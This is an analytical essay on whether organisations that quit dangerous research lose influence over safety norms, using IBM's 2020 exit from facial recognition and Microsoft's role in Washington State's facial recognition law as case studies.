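# Does giving up risky research cost a lab its influence over that field's safety rules?

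## The claim, and how it can be tested

Organisations working on dangerous technologies sometimes decide to stop. For example, companies have stopped selling facial recognition, and virologists have suspended experiments that might make a flu virus spread more easily. People often warn against such decisions, arguing that whoever leaves a field loses any say in how the rest of it behaves, because the work continues elsewhere and the people still doing it write the safety rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gives a version of this argument as one reason for building frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time.

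Here, "safety rules" means safety norms, which are any rules, standards or shared practices meant to limit harm from a technology, from statutes to unwritten habits among laboratories. Influence is a change in a safety norm that would not have happened without the organisation. By this definition, a company can sit on every committee in its industry and have no influence, if the committees would have produced the same text without it.

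Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The organisations that shape a field's safety norms are those with technical expertise, seats on the bodies that write the rules, and credibility with the other people involved.
2. Expertise depends on active research in the field.
3. Seats depend on active research in the field.
4. Credibility depends on active research in the field.
5. So an organisation that stops its research forfeits its influence.

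People who give the warning usually treat the three middle premises as one. The premises should be assessed separately, because each rests on a different kind of evidence and some of that evidence is much stronger than the rest. The argument also assumes that the organisation had influence to lose. Even if stopping does forfeit influence, that justifies continuing only if the influence outweighs the harm the continued work does.

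### What counts as stopping

An exit means that an organisation ends its research, development or sales in an area and states no plan to return. A pause is a halt that the organisation declares temporary or ties to a condition. In a partial refusal, the organisation stays in the field but rules out particular uses or customers.

The argument applies best when a lab leaves the research entirely. It applies only weakly to a partial refusal, in which the lab continues the research and loses only some of its customers. How well it applies to a pause depends on how long the pause lasts compared with how fast the lab's skills and contacts decay.

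A company can also withdraw a product but keep the laboratory that developed it, and its expertise should then survive more or less intact. Or it can close the laboratory and keep selling its existing products. The warning's premises are about research, but people often apply it to decisions about sales.

### Expertise

The best-known support for the link between research and expertise comes from the study of business innovation. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends mostly on what its people already know. People need to know a good deal about a subject to see that a new result matters, take it in and apply it commercially. Cohen and Levinthal call this ability absorptive capacity. Much of it is a by-product of a firm's own research, because the work done to produce inventions also gives the firm staff who can understand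 other people's.

The part of Cohen and Levinthal's theory that bears on exits is what they call lockout. When a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, its staff gradually lose the background they need to notice important developments there, so they see no reason to go back in. Catching up also gets more expensive, because new knowledge builds on old. Cohen and Levinthal think such a firm may never recover, and they quote Robert Reich's complaint about Monsanto, which had given up making a type of silicon: "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on." They doubt that a firm can simply buy the knowledge back, because new specialists need time to learn how the firm works, and the firm can't make much use of them without competent people already on staff.

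Parts of the same article support the other side. Firms can also build absorptive capacity through manufacturing experience and by sending staff away for advanced training. A firm's own research matters most where outside knowledge is hard to learn, and makes no difference where anyone can learn it without special skill. The theory is also about turning knowledge into products, while someone on a safety committee needs to judge whether a proposed limit would work, which is often, though not always, easier.

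The bar may not be lower for nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Such skills decay without practice and die out if nobody passes them on. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design stopped for long enough, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, and building them again would be more like reinventing them than following a recipe.

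Part of their evidence is historical. By April 1943 the physics of an atomic bomb was largely worked out, and the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because the rest would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000, according to the version of the study that MacKenzie later published in *Knowing Machines*. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to copy an American design, but still had to work out much of it for themselves.

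The rest comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, yet they said that even the modern ones left out major pieces of physics and needed checking against real explosions. They thought a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield was "pretty good". Many dreaded a permanent test ban, under which certifying that the remaining weapons were safe and reliable would depend far more on simulation. Weapons designers have an obvious interest in more testing, which is a reason to discount their views somewhat. Still, this is about the best evidence there is for the premise on expertise, because judging whether a weapon is safe seems to take the same skill as making one.

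It is less clear how far this applies to a company or a university group. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a break in practice of about two generations, but an organisation that left a field three years ago still employs people who did the work, or can call them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that earlier programmes leave behind useful information about how hard the task is, that neighbouring industries keep some of the relevant skills alive, and that there may be simpler ways to build a crude weapon.

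The sociologist Harry Collins's experience challenges the premise more directly. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the end of the decade he was joining in their technical arguments without being a physicist. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, over whether the team had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to justify building machines four kilometres long. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace their concept of interactional expertise partly to this experience. Interactional expertise, a term they first published in 2002, is the ability to discuss and judge a field's work without being able to do it. People acquire it by spending a long time with those who have contributory expertise, the skill to do the work.

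Collins and Evans go much further. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" is that no test involving language alone could, in principle, tell a person who has only interactional expertise from a practitioner. They tried to disprove it with imitation games, in which a judge questions hidden players and guesses from their answers who has a given experience and who is talking as if they did. To their surprise, the hypothesis held even for blind people talking about a sighted world, where it had seemed likely to fail. They still call it a conjecture that may be wrong, partly because it is hard to show that a person learned something only from talk.

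If this is roughly right, an organisation could stop its research and still be effective on a committee, since committee work consists almost entirely of talk. But Collins and Evans suspect that interactional expertise would fade or become inaccurate without regular contact with people who do the work. The organisation's influence may therefore depend on whether practitioners still invite its staff to workshops and tell them about results before publishing. Keeping up should be manageable in a field that publishes nearly everything. Where the important results are trade secrets or classified, it may be impossible from outside, however good the staff once were.

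### Seats

A standards body is a committee, or group of committees, whose members agree on technical specifications. Admission rarely depends on doing research. The members of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are national standards bodies, one for each country. These send delegations to ISO's technical committees and nominate the experts who draft texts, so an engineer usually joins through the matching committee at home. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has governments as members and lets companies take part for a fee. In the United States, bodies accredited by the American National Standards Institute are open to any firm with a direct and material interest in the technology, and they decide by consensus (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010, *Social Capital for Hire?*). A firm that had closed its laboratory but still bought or used the technology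 could presumably show such an interest, though one that had left the field altogether might struggle to.

Joining a body that writes rules does not guarantee influence over them. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, studied the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), an alliance that standards organisations from three continents formed in 1998 to write specifications for mobile phone networks. Companies join through one of those organisations, and any member firm can propose a new feature, but the proposal goes on the agenda only if at least four members support it. More than 300 firms belonged in 2000. Only 58 of them joined any of the coalitions behind that year's 363 proposals, and most of the others were probably there to learn.

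Leiponen then examined what correlated with influence among 122 of the member firms. The measures of influence were how central a firm was in the network of proposal coalitions, how many committee chairs and vice-chairs it held, and what share of its requests to change existing specifications were approved. The possible explanations included firm size, patents, private alliances and membership of other industry associations.

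Outside memberships were the best predictor. They predicted every measure, and each additional membership was associated with roughly a quarter more chairs, other things equal. Patents that a firm had declared essential to the standard are probably the closest thing in the data to a record of relevant research. They predicted a central place in the coalitions but had no detectable relation to chairs or successful change requests.

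Telecom operators mostly buy and run equipment that other companies develop, yet they held about five times as many chairs as otherwise similar firms. Computer and consumer electronics companies, which Leiponen thinks were probably doing research in the area without having launched products, did worse than others on every measure. On this committee, then, firms gained much more influence from being customers than from doing research without a place in the market.

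These are correlations from a single period, in a sample that leans towards large listed companies, and influential firms may simply join more consortia. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, came closer to showing cause and effect by following firms over time and using two disruptions, a merger of industry consortia and the entry of Asian firms. Taking part in consortia increased what firms contributed to new specifications, and the connections they made there helped their change requests. A bigger worry is whether these findings apply to safety rules. Everyone at 3GPP wanted some agreement because phones that cannot connect to each other are worthless, whereas a safety rule may burden the firms negotiating it for the benefit of people who aren't involved.

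The people who hold committee seats also change jobs. Dokko and Rosenkopf followed engineers as they moved between firms on a US wireless standards committee. Hiring a well-connected engineer increased the new employer's influence. Losing staff had no direct effect on the old employer's influence; the effect depended on how the firm's business strategy was changing at the time. This offers little reassurance to an organisation that leaves a field, because leaving is itself a major change of strategy. The study does suggest that some influence moves with engineers to their next employer, which may be a rival or a regulator.

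### Credibility

The terms used in this part of the debate come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman worried that easy exit weakens voice, because those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Applied to a technical field, this is a serious argument for staying, since careless laboratories would be left to shape the safety rules if careful ones left.

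The book has arguments for both sides, however. Hirschman thought voice works better with a believable threat of exit behind it, because a member who will plainly never leave is easy to ignore. He also criticized officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration, telling themselves that they did more good inside. And he pointed out that nobody can fully exit from some things. Parents who take their children out of the state schools, for example, still live in a town whose people those schools educate. Likewise, a laboratory that gives up dangerous research is still exposed to the danger, so it has a reason to keep speaking up.

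Against the warning stands the idea of a costly signal, which economists associate with Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. A message is more believable if sending it would not pay for someone who didn't mean it. Say that a company would lose profit *P* by leaving a field and gain *R* from a better reputation. If it is sincerely worried about the technology, it also puts a value *H* on the harm that its leaving would prevent. A sincere company leaves when *R* + *H* is greater than *P*. A company that only wants the applause leaves when *R* alone is greater than *P*. So an exit separates the two only when

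*R* < *P* < *R* + *H*.

If the business was already failing, *P* is small and both kinds of company leave, so observers learn nothing about their motives. *H* depends on the competition. If rivals would pick up the same customers within a month, leaving prevents little harm, and even a sincere company has less reason to leave.

How much others trust a company after it leaves a field also depends on who they are. A legislator may well trust it more for having given up revenue. The engineers on a standards committee may trust it less, because it can now demand strict rules, or say anything else about the field, without losing any more money.

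### How the premises come apart, and what to ask

The argument holds only if all three sources of influence fall together when research stops, and there is little reason to expect that. A lab can lose its seat on the day of the announcement, while its expertise may take years to fade and its credibility may rise with one audience as it falls with another. If expertise and a sympathetic legislator are enough to change a law, losing the seat hardly matters. The first premise is also doubtful, because courts, parliaments and large buyers make rules too, and none of them has to do research to do so.

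So the warning could be right about one organisation and wrong about the next. Five questions help to tell which:

1. **What influence did the organisation have before?** A norm that it demonstrably changed counts for much more than a seat or a quotation in the press. An organisation with no influence had none to forfeit.
2. **What exactly stopped?** It may have been research, development or sales, for all uses or for some, with or without a date or condition for starting again.
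3. **Who filled the gap?** A rival with looser standards may have taken over the customers and the committee place, or nobody may have.
4. **What changed afterwards?** Expertise, seats and credibility need separate answers, and the norms themselves need another. An organisation can lose a seat without any rule turning out differently.
5. **What else could explain the change?** Scandals, elections, court rulings and new technical results all move safety norms, and they don't wait for companies to make up their minds.

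The last question is the hardest, because influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company sells voice-cloning software and has one of the twenty votes on a committee deciding whether cloned speech must carry a hidden mark. The company wants the mark to be compulsory. In March it leaves the business and gives up its seat, and in September the committee votes 12 to 7 to make the mark voluntary. The company's own vote would only have made it 12 to 8. Critics who blame the exit for the result have to believe that the company would have persuaded three of the twelve by September, though it had persuaded nobody in two years of meetings.

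Suppose parliament makes the mark compulsory the following spring, and two members quote the company's farewell statement in the debate. The company's admirers say that leaving worked, but telephone fraud had been in the news all winter, and a ministry had drafted the bill before the company left. The order of events doesn't settle either dispute. Earlier votes, dated drafts, testimony from members who changed their minds, or a comparison with a similar country where the company never did business would help.

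## IBM leaves facial recognition, 2020

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress about racial justice. Most of the letter was about police reform and job training. In a short passage on technology, IBM (2020) announced that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Recognition software identifies people from images of their faces, and analysis software guesses traits such as age and sex. Krishna added that IBM opposed using any such technology, including other companies' products, for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

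It is not entirely clear what IBM stopped. The letter mentions only what IBM offered to customers. The Verge reported that day that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, and the trade press repeated the claim. The Verge's report is available in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020). IBM also continued to support customers who already had the software, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. If The Verge was right, this was a full exit, since IBM named no date or condition for returning. If IBM stopped only what the letter mentions, it withdrew a product and its researchers could continue their work. Krishna also left "general purpose" undefined, which caused trouble three years later.

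His requests to Congress were mostly about the police. He wanted more misconduct cases in federal courts, a national register of misconduct, and changes to qualified immunity, the doctrine that shields officials from many lawsuits for damages. On facial recognition, he asked for a national dialogue on "whether and how" domestic police should use it. He also thought anyone selling or using AI for law enforcement should test it for bias, audit the tests and report the results. He did not propose a ban or a licensing scheme. One commentator, who reprinted the whole letter in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, predicted the decision would cost IBM some sales but win it allies in government.

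### What IBM had to lose

IBM was not a leading supplier to the police. Many US forces bought from lesser-known companies such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec, and a smaller number worked with Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In wake of George Floyd's death, IBM gets out of the facial recognition business* (2020). CNBC reported at the time that the business had not earned IBM significant revenue. IBM probably gave up little profit, which weakens the case for treating its exit as a costly signal, since a company that only wanted praise might have left too.

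The best-known measurements of its software were also embarrassing. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians through three companies' tools for guessing a person's sex. IBM's tool was wrong about 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women and 0.3 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, the widest gap of the three. When the audit was repeated in 2019, IBM's new version was still wrong about roughly 17 per cent of the darker-skinned women, while Microsoft's error rate for the same group was by then below 2 per cent. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, so these figures don't show how good IBM's software was at identification.

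*IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) recalled the 2018 audit and a dataset of about a million faces. IBM had released the dataset in 2019 to help researchers reduce bias, but the photographs came from Flickr, and IBM had not asked the people in them for permission. By early 2020, Illinois residents were suing IBM under their state's biometric privacy law. So IBM had reasons to leave that were unrelated to George Floyd's death, though Krishna may still have been sincere.

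IBM's research record was stronger than its products. In 2001, for example, its researchers Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle proposed what researchers now call cancelable biometrics. A system stores a deliberately distorted version of a fingerprint or face. If thieves steal the record, the operator can cancel it and issue a new distortion, even though the person can't get a new face. This is fairly direct safety research, and a lab that really left the field would lose the ability to do this kind of work.

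IBM had also tried to shape the law. IBM's *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*, a policy paper, came out in November 2019. In it IBM distinguished three kinds of system:

- **Detection** finds that there is a face in an image, without saying whose it is. A city might use it to count pedestrians.
- **Authentication** compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks. This is "1-to-1" matching.
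- **Matching** compares a face with a whole database, as when police look for a suspect. This is "1-to-many" matching.

IBM wanted the rules to depend on the use and the user. It thought companies should generally get people's consent before using facial recognition to authenticate them, and that police forces should publish regular reports on their use of the technology and have humans check its results. It also wanted export controls, above all on 1-to-many systems, and a ban on using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. But IBM firmly opposed "blanket bans", which cities such as San Francisco had begun to pass.

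Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019) pointed out that Microsoft, Amazon and the US Chamber of Commerce were also asking for federal regulation, and that the companies stood to gain from keeping the market open. Because IBM was one of several asking for the same thing, and cities were passing bans anyway, it is very hard to find a norm that IBM had changed by June 2020.

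IBM's position changed in one respect when it left facial recognition. In 2019 it assumed that police would use the technology and argued about the conditions, but in 2020 Krishna asked whether they should use it at all. IBM could hardly have raised that question while it had a product to sell them.

### Amazon's moratorium and the police bill

Two days after the letter, Amazon announced that for one year it would not let police use the face comparison feature of Rekognition, its image analysis service. It made an exception for organisations searching for missing children and victims of trafficking, and said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Amazon paused only this use, and went on developing Rekognition and selling it to everyone else. The day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft announced its own limit on sales to US police.

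Congress did not pass a law that year, and in 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "indefinitely". It was still in force in 2023, when a spokeswoman told Wilding that it covered police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations (*IBM promised to back off facial recognition*). In early 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that Rekognition has many features that don't compare faces.

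Amazon's decision is the most likely thing IBM influenced in 2020, if it influenced anything. The order of events fits, and once one large company had called the technology a threat to civil rights, it was presumably more awkward for the next to keep selling it to police. But Amazon had other reasons. The Los Angeles Times noted that it had drawn more opposition from privacy advocates than any other company since Rekognition came out in 2016, and in June 2020 protesters were filling American streets. Testimony from people involved in Amazon's decision might settle whether IBM affected it, but none is public. Any influence IBM did have here came from leaving, which is the opposite of what the warning predicts.

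The moratorium may also have changed little for the police. Most forces that used facial recognition were not customers of IBM or Amazon. Clearview AI, a New York startup that had collected billions of photographs from the internet, was still selling to them. IBM's exit left almost no gap, and specialist suppliers that could fill it were already in the market.

The bill Krishna praised was the Justice in Policing Act, which House Democrats introduced on the day of his letter. It included limits on using facial recognition with federal officers' cameras. Its sponsors had written these limits before IBM's announcement, so the announcement can't have prompted them. The House passed the bill that month and a new version in March 2021. Two days before the second vote, Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice-president for government and regulatory affairs, wrote to Congress in support. His four reasons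 concerned police accountability, immunity, investigations and reporting on the use of force, not facial recognition (Padilla, 2021).

Talks in the Senate collapsed that September and the bill never became law. This is a poor test of the warning, though, because the senators disagreed largely over qualified immunity, and expertise in facial recognition would have given a company no special authority on that issue.

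### The call for export controls

IBM's most detailed attempt to influence the rules came three months after it left the field. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods and software that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries. Some items are listed because police can use them to abuse people. The list included fingerprint analysers but not facial recognition. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the United States restricted exports to China of items such as restraints and helmets, but mostly did not restrict the servers and software behind modern surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows*.

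In July 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) asked for public comments by 15 September on its crime-control items, including whether to require licences for facial recognition software. On 11 September IBM said that it should, Reuters reported (Shepardson, 2020, *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*). Padilla published a list of recommendations and offered IBM's expertise to help put them into practice. *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology* (Ventas de Seguridad) gives the list in full. It was more specific than anything in the 2019 paper, so IBM's staff clearly still knew how the technology worked, as would be expected after only three months.

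On 6 October, within four weeks of IBM's comment, the Bureau issued a final rule under which it would consider human rights when reviewing nearly all export licences, not only those for crime-control items (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020)). The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2020) had found the same rule on the department's agenda at the beginning of July, already past its target date of January 2020. The Bureau had therefore planned the rule before IBM left facial recognition, so IBM cannot be credited with prompting it.

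The proposal that resembles IBM's came almost four years later. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed putting facial recognition on the control list, and it wrote that the comments from 2020 had informed the proposal. The two compare as follows:

| IBM's request, September 2020 | The Bureau's proposal, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Concentrate on 1-to-many systems and leave alone uses such as unlocking a phone | Controls systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, and exempts those that only check whether someone may use a device, car or building |
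| Control both the high-resolution cameras and the matching software | Controls complete systems, their specially designed components, and software for matching facial features |
| Limit some governments' access to the large-scale computing parts these systems need | No special limit on computing parts, but a licence for anything on the control list that is going to police and security agencies in embargoed countries and state sponsors of terrorism |
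| Restrict access to online collections of faces for training 1-to-many systems | No such restriction |
| Redraw the crime-control country groups to reflect recent human rights records | Keeps existing country groups |
| Act together with allies, for example through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate their export controls | Controls that the United States would impose alone |

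The first two rows match fairly well and the last three don't. The better evidence for IBM's influence is in the Bureau's account of the other comments. Eleven of the 22 it received favoured controls based on who the buyer is and what the buyer will do, rather than additions to the list. Exporters warned that a list would be too broad and would soon be out of date. The Bureau proposed both kinds of control. IBM had been asking for an addition to the list since 2019, and its request may have carried more weight because it came from a technology company when much of industry was opposed.

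Still, the 2024 proposal would probably look much the same without IBM's comment. The Bureau does not name IBM, and it had raised the idea of licences for facial recognition before IBM replied. Other commenters told it how governments were using the technology to track people. In October 2019 it had already restricted exports to several Chinese facial recognition companies because of their part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

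Organisations could comment on the Bureau's 2024 proposal without having a seat or a laboratory. Ten human rights organisations supported it and asked for more controls on identifying people at a distance (Biometric Update's *Human rights groups want tighter US export controls for facial recognition*). They included Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which have never been in the facial recognition business. IBM also kept its access to officials. It advised the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which the two governments set up in 2021, to make facial recognition a priority for multilateral export controls.

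None of this has produced a binding rule. In August 2026 six members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to finish its proposed export controls on facial recognition systems, in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026). They wrote that American companies could still export these systems to security agencies in countries such as China for domestic surveillance, and they blamed both Democratic and Republican administrations for the delay. The department had withdrawn a proposal to change its list of crime-control items, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, but it isn't clear whether this was the facial recognition proposal.

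It seems unlikely that IBM failed because it had left. Senators, large human rights organisations and everyone still in the business who wanted the same controls failed too. IBM had also made essentially the same request before its exit, without success.

### Committees and tests

IBM could have lost influence by losing seats on the committees that write standards for biometrics, the technologies that identify people by their bodies or behaviour. The main international committee is SC 37, which belongs to a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are countries, so IBM never had a vote there. American companies take part through INCITS, a US standards organisation for information technology, whose biometrics committee prepares the American position.

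In 1998 IBM helped set up the BioAPI Consortium to write a common programming interface for biometric devices, which later became a US standard and then an international one. But no available roster shows IBM joining or leaving the INCITS committee around 2020, or losing a place in the American delegation to SC 37, so there is no evidence that IBM lost a seat because of its exit from facial recognition. It might have given one up quietly, or it might not have held one by then. The rules didn't obviously require IBM to leave, because a company that still had customers for the software could show the direct and material interest that such committees ask for.

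A seat on SC 37 would have helped IBM with only some of what it wanted. The committee's standards cover matters such as the format of face images, ways to detect someone holding up a photograph or wearing a mask, and methods for measuring errors. In 2024 it published a standard on measuring differences in error rates between demographic groups, which is close to the bias testing in Krishna's letter. But the committee does not decide whether police may scan a crowd, which was the larger part of IBM's complaint.

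The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs probably the most influential tests of facial recognition. Developers anywhere in the world can submit software, which NIST runs on images they haven't seen, and it publishes the results by name. In December 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. This finding did the most to establish bias as a technical fact, and it came from an agency that sells no facial recognition. Several large Chinese companies regularly took part in the tests, but Amazon did not submit its software. IBM appears not to have been among the 99 developers either, so it had no place in these tests to give up.

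Much of the worry about who writes these rules concerns the ITU. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, and the newspaper's sources feared that the drafts favoured the companies' own products and neglected privacy. The drafts can't be an effect of IBM's exit, though people sometimes cite them as an example of what happens when Western companies step back, because they date from 2019, when IBM was still selling facial recognition. If anything, they are slight evidence against the warning about stepping back, since IBM's presence in the market didn't prevent them.

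### The British contract

IBM's exit was less complete than many people had assumed. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration, to build a national platform for matching biometrics. According to the contract notice, which Wilding obtained with The Verge, IBM would start with fingerprints, then add facial matching for immigration officials and finally for the police.

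The platform compares a photograph with a database of many people, so it is a 1-to-many system in the terminology of IBM's 2019 paper. In September 2020, IBM had singled out such systems as the kind "most likely to be used" for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

An IBM spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the pledge. He said that IBM still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and that the Home Office would use the platform to identify suspects, not for mass surveillance. The platform could not take in video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. Campaigners rejected this defence. Matt Mahmoudi, a technology researcher at Amnesty International, said that no use of 1-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, and that IBM should honour its earlier statements. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused the company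 of being willing to step over George Floyd's body for a contract.

On the wording alone, IBM has a case, because a system for one ministry is arguably not "general purpose" and searching a database for a suspect is different from watching a street. The contract also fits IBM's 2019 position, which accepted police matching with human checks and public reporting. It fits much less well with the impression IBM gave in 2020. Krishna had questioned whether police should use the technology at all, and IBM did little to correct the many reports that it had given up development and research. If IBM had wanted to keep the option of building police systems, it could have said so in the letter.

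Three years after the announcement, IBM could still persuade a government that it was competent to deliver a large facial matching system. Its own research may not have survived, since a contractor can buy the matching algorithm from a specialist and do the rest itself. But it's hard to describe IBM as locked out of the field in Cohen and Levinthal's sense.

IBM's biggest loss seems to have been credibility, at least with the campaigners who might have been its natural allies on export controls. They now have a reason to check its next promise for loopholes. The Home Office evidently took a different view, and there is no sign that American officials changed their view of IBM. The loss came from IBM's return to facial recognition rather than its exit, because the campaigners were objecting to a contract that IBM would not have had if it had stayed out.

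The dispute is also a reason to be less impressed by the original announcement. A company gives up less if an undefined phrase in its promise leaves it room to return, so its exit is a weaker signal even if it fully means to stay away. IBM could have avoided this by making a narrower and firmer promise, such as never to build 1-to-many face matching for any police force, but it would then have lost the last stage of the Home Office contract, and possibly all of it.

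## Microsoft and Axon refuse some uses of facial recognition and stay in the field

Microsoft and Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, also had doubts about facial recognition around the time IBM left the field. Each ruled out certain uses but continued with the rest. If companies lose influence by leaving a field, Microsoft and Axon should have ended up with more than IBM did.

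### Microsoft asks for a law

In July 2018 Microsoft was being criticized, partly by its own employees, over its work for US immigration authorities. Its president, Brad Smith, responded with a blog post, *Facial recognition technology* (2018), asking for regulation. He thought it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate it.

Smith gave details in a speech that December (Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018)). He wanted sellers to explain what their software could and couldn't do, and to let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. He also wanted people to review the software's results before anyone acted on them in a way that seriously affected someone. He said police should be allowed to use it to follow a particular person through public places only with a court order or in an emergency, and shops that used it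 should put up notices. He argued that without a law, companies with scruples would lose sales to companies without them, so the same minimum rules should apply to all.

Smith also had a commercial reason. He worried that abuses would put people off useful applications in business and policing, according to FCW's *Microsoft president calls for government oversight on facial recognition* (2018). Like IBM a year later, he wanted rules that would let the market keep growing.

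### Washington State's law

Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington State, which in 2020 passed one of the first detailed American laws on government use of facial recognition, SB 6280. *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (Washington State Legislature, 2020) lists ten senators as sponsors. The first, Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft as a program manager. Washington's legislators sit part-time, and many have other jobs. The Senate passed the final version by 27 votes to 21 on 12 March. The governor signed it on 31 March, and it took effect in July 2021.

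The law applies to state and local agencies, including the police, but not to private companies. Its main requirements, in the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, are these:

- **Public notice.** An agency must tell its city council or equivalent body that it intends to use facial recognition. It must then write an accountability report on the system's purpose, limits and data handling, and hold community meetings before finishing it.
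- **Human review.** A trained person must review decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as those about housing, jobs or criminal justice.
- **Testing.** The agency must test the system in working conditions before using it for such decisions. The supplier must give independent testers a way to check the software, and must act if they find unfair differences between groups.
- **Surveillance.** Agencies need a warrant for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification or persistent tracking. There are exceptions for emergencies, and for court orders to find missing people or identify the dead.
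- **Criminal cases.** Police can't treat a match as their only ground for probable cause, and defendants must learn before trial that police used the technology on them.

The rules on human review, independent testing and surveillance closely match Smith's speech, down to the phrase "meaningful human review". The accountability report and the meetings, which don't come from the speech, are closer to a surveillance ordinance that Seattle passed in 2017. Smith's proposals for private businesses went into a separate privacy bill, which failed that year. So Microsoft got about half of the rules it had asked for, and those applied more to its customers than to itself.

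Civil liberties groups opposed the bill. The Washington branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted a moratorium so that the communities most exposed to police surveillance could help decide whether agencies should use facial recognition at all. It objected that the bill assumed agencies would use the technology and would make that use look legitimate. It also thought human review was a weak protection, because an agency could still use facial recognition to help decide who gets housing or health care as long as a trained employee checked the result.

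The law's drafting also left gaps. The warrant rule doesn't cover the most common police use, which is searching a database for a suspect's photograph after a crime. According to the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020), tracking someone without identifying them counts as persistent only if the agency keeps the face template for more than 48 hours or combines it with other data. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a law firm, noted that agencies with a contract in place before the law took effect would not need an accountability report until they renewed or extended it. The firm said this could lead agencies to sign new contracts before then, and thought it was probably one reason campaigners asked for a ban.

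Whether Microsoft's influence served safety or its own sales depends on what Washington would have done without the company. If the state would have passed a moratorium, Microsoft helped replace a strong rule with a weak one. But it seems more likely that the state would have passed no law, leaving police in most of the state with no specific limits on the technology. Even the milder bill passed narrowly, and a moratorium bill backed by the ACLU had failed in 2019. Cities, which would have to comply with the law, also lobbied for a weaker version that required fewer reports (Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020)). The law left room for stricter local rules, and in 2021 King County, which includes Microsoft's home town of Redmond, banned its own agencies from using the technology. In 2022 Colorado passed a law with much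 the same structure as Washington's.

So the law was probably a modest gain for safety, and Microsoft probably deserves some credit. But it is hard to find a provision that hurt the company. Microsoft already sold its software over the internet, so opening it to testers was fairly easy, whereas suppliers that install software on a customer's computers had more to change. The law's limits on surveillance mostly affected sales that Microsoft was already turning down. In 2019 Smith said Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over.

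Microsoft's influence in Washington State more likely came from being one of the state's largest employers, with lobbyists and a detailed proposal ready, than from selling facial recognition to the police. By its own account, it had no such sales in the United States. A company that had dropped facial recognition a year earlier might have kept most of those advantages.

### Microsoft's own limits

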